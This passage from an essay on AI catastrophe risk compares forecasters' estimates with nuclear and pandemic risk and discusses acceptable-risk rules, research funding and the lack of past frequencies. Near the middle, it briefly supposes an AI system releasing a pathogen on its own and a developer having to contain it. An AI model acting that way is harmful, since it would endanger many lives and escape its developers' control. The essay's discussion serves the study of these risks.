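The comparison does not specify what counts as a flight. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is 38,000 times the limit if all AI development until 2100 is one flight, and nearly 500 times the limit if each year is a separate flight. Fodor's estimate, spread evenly over a century, comes to one in 20 million a year, which would be within the limit.

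But Price also asks people who dismiss the danger to consider that they might be wrong. Suppose someone accepts Fodor's 1 in 200,000 but gives a one-in-1,000 chance that Ord's 1 in 10 is right instead. That small doubt alone adds

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000, which is 20 times Fodor's whole estimate. An argument that AI is safe therefore has to be extremely reliable before it justifies ignoring the risk. The rule doesn't show that every precaution is worthwhile, since delaying useful AI could also cost lives. It shows that the danger deserves serious study.

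Price wrote the essay in response to an editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of "AI doomsday", but he says the rule applies "from aviation to zoo-keeping". The rule doesn't depend on how AI works, and aviation regulators already follow it when they set stricter limits for more destructive failures. Under this rule, AI differs from other dangerous technologies only in how much could go wrong.

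### How much vigilance, and which kind

A probability can help a government decide how much effort a peril deserves, but it doesn't indicate whether inspectors can find what they're looking for. Even if AI and nuclear weapons each had a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, inspectors could not measure a model's intentions the way they can weigh plutonium.

How much effort to put into each risk depends on more than its probability. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely. When they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks, the superforecasters ended up putting nuclear risk first. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as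 underfunded and so thought an extra dollar would do more good there.

Low estimates can also depend on vigilance that doesn't exist yet. Some participants thought a disaster unlikely because they expected governments to regulate AI successfully. If a government cited their forecasts as a reason not to regulate, it would remove one of the reasons the forecasts were low.

AI risk and pandemic risk also overlap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched expert teams at tasks such as solving problems in a virology laboratory. Screening DNA orders would help stop a person from using AI to cause such an epidemic. Williams thinks some of the tournament's experts may have had in mind an AI system that released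 the pathogen on its own. To guard against that, the developer would also have to contain the system.

Researchers could learn more about the kind of vigilance AI risk needs by asking forecasters about particular practices. Williams regrets that the tournament asked only for overall probabilities and recommends asking how the risk would change under different policies. If forecasters expected that having ten times as many inspectors would barely change AI risk, that would be a hint that inspection rests on a false premise, though someone would still have to work out which one.

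### Perils without a past frequency

Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting past cases, as an insurer can with house fires, and estimates differ widely as a result. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups looked for events in the next few years that might change their minds, but they expected that finding out whether those events happened would close the gap by only about one percentage point.

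Nuclear war doesn't have a useful past frequency either. Most tournament participants who looked for one settled on zero, because no nuclear attack has come close to killing a tenth of humanity. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Some used the 3/*n* rule for events that have not yet happened, which puts the yearly risk below about 3.9 per cent after 77 years without a catastrophe. A yearly risk at that limit would mean a 95 per cent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, so the superforecasters' 4 per cent must rest mainly on judgement. Some participants tried counting near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, but they then had to guess how likely each had been to end in war.

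Experts and superforecasters disagree to a similar degree about nuclear war. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports a survey of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters on the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI, seven times for nuclear weapons and 100 times for engineered pathogens, though only seven experts answered on pathogens. The gap for AI stands out mainly in percentage points, because both groups gave AI higher probabilities.

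States guard against nuclear war without a past frequency to work from, by studying false alarms and improving the systems that produced them, so the lack of one doesn't make AI different in kind. But AI forecasters have less information than nuclear forecasters, who know how many warheads exist and roughly what each would destroy. Much of the disagreement among nuclear forecasters about extinction concerns how far smoke from burning cities would cool the planet. AI forecasters disagree about what the dangerous system would be, whether it would have goals and whether people would give it power. The incidents of 2026 have given them some near misses to count, but they still have to guess how often a breach like the one at Hugging Face would end in catastrophe.
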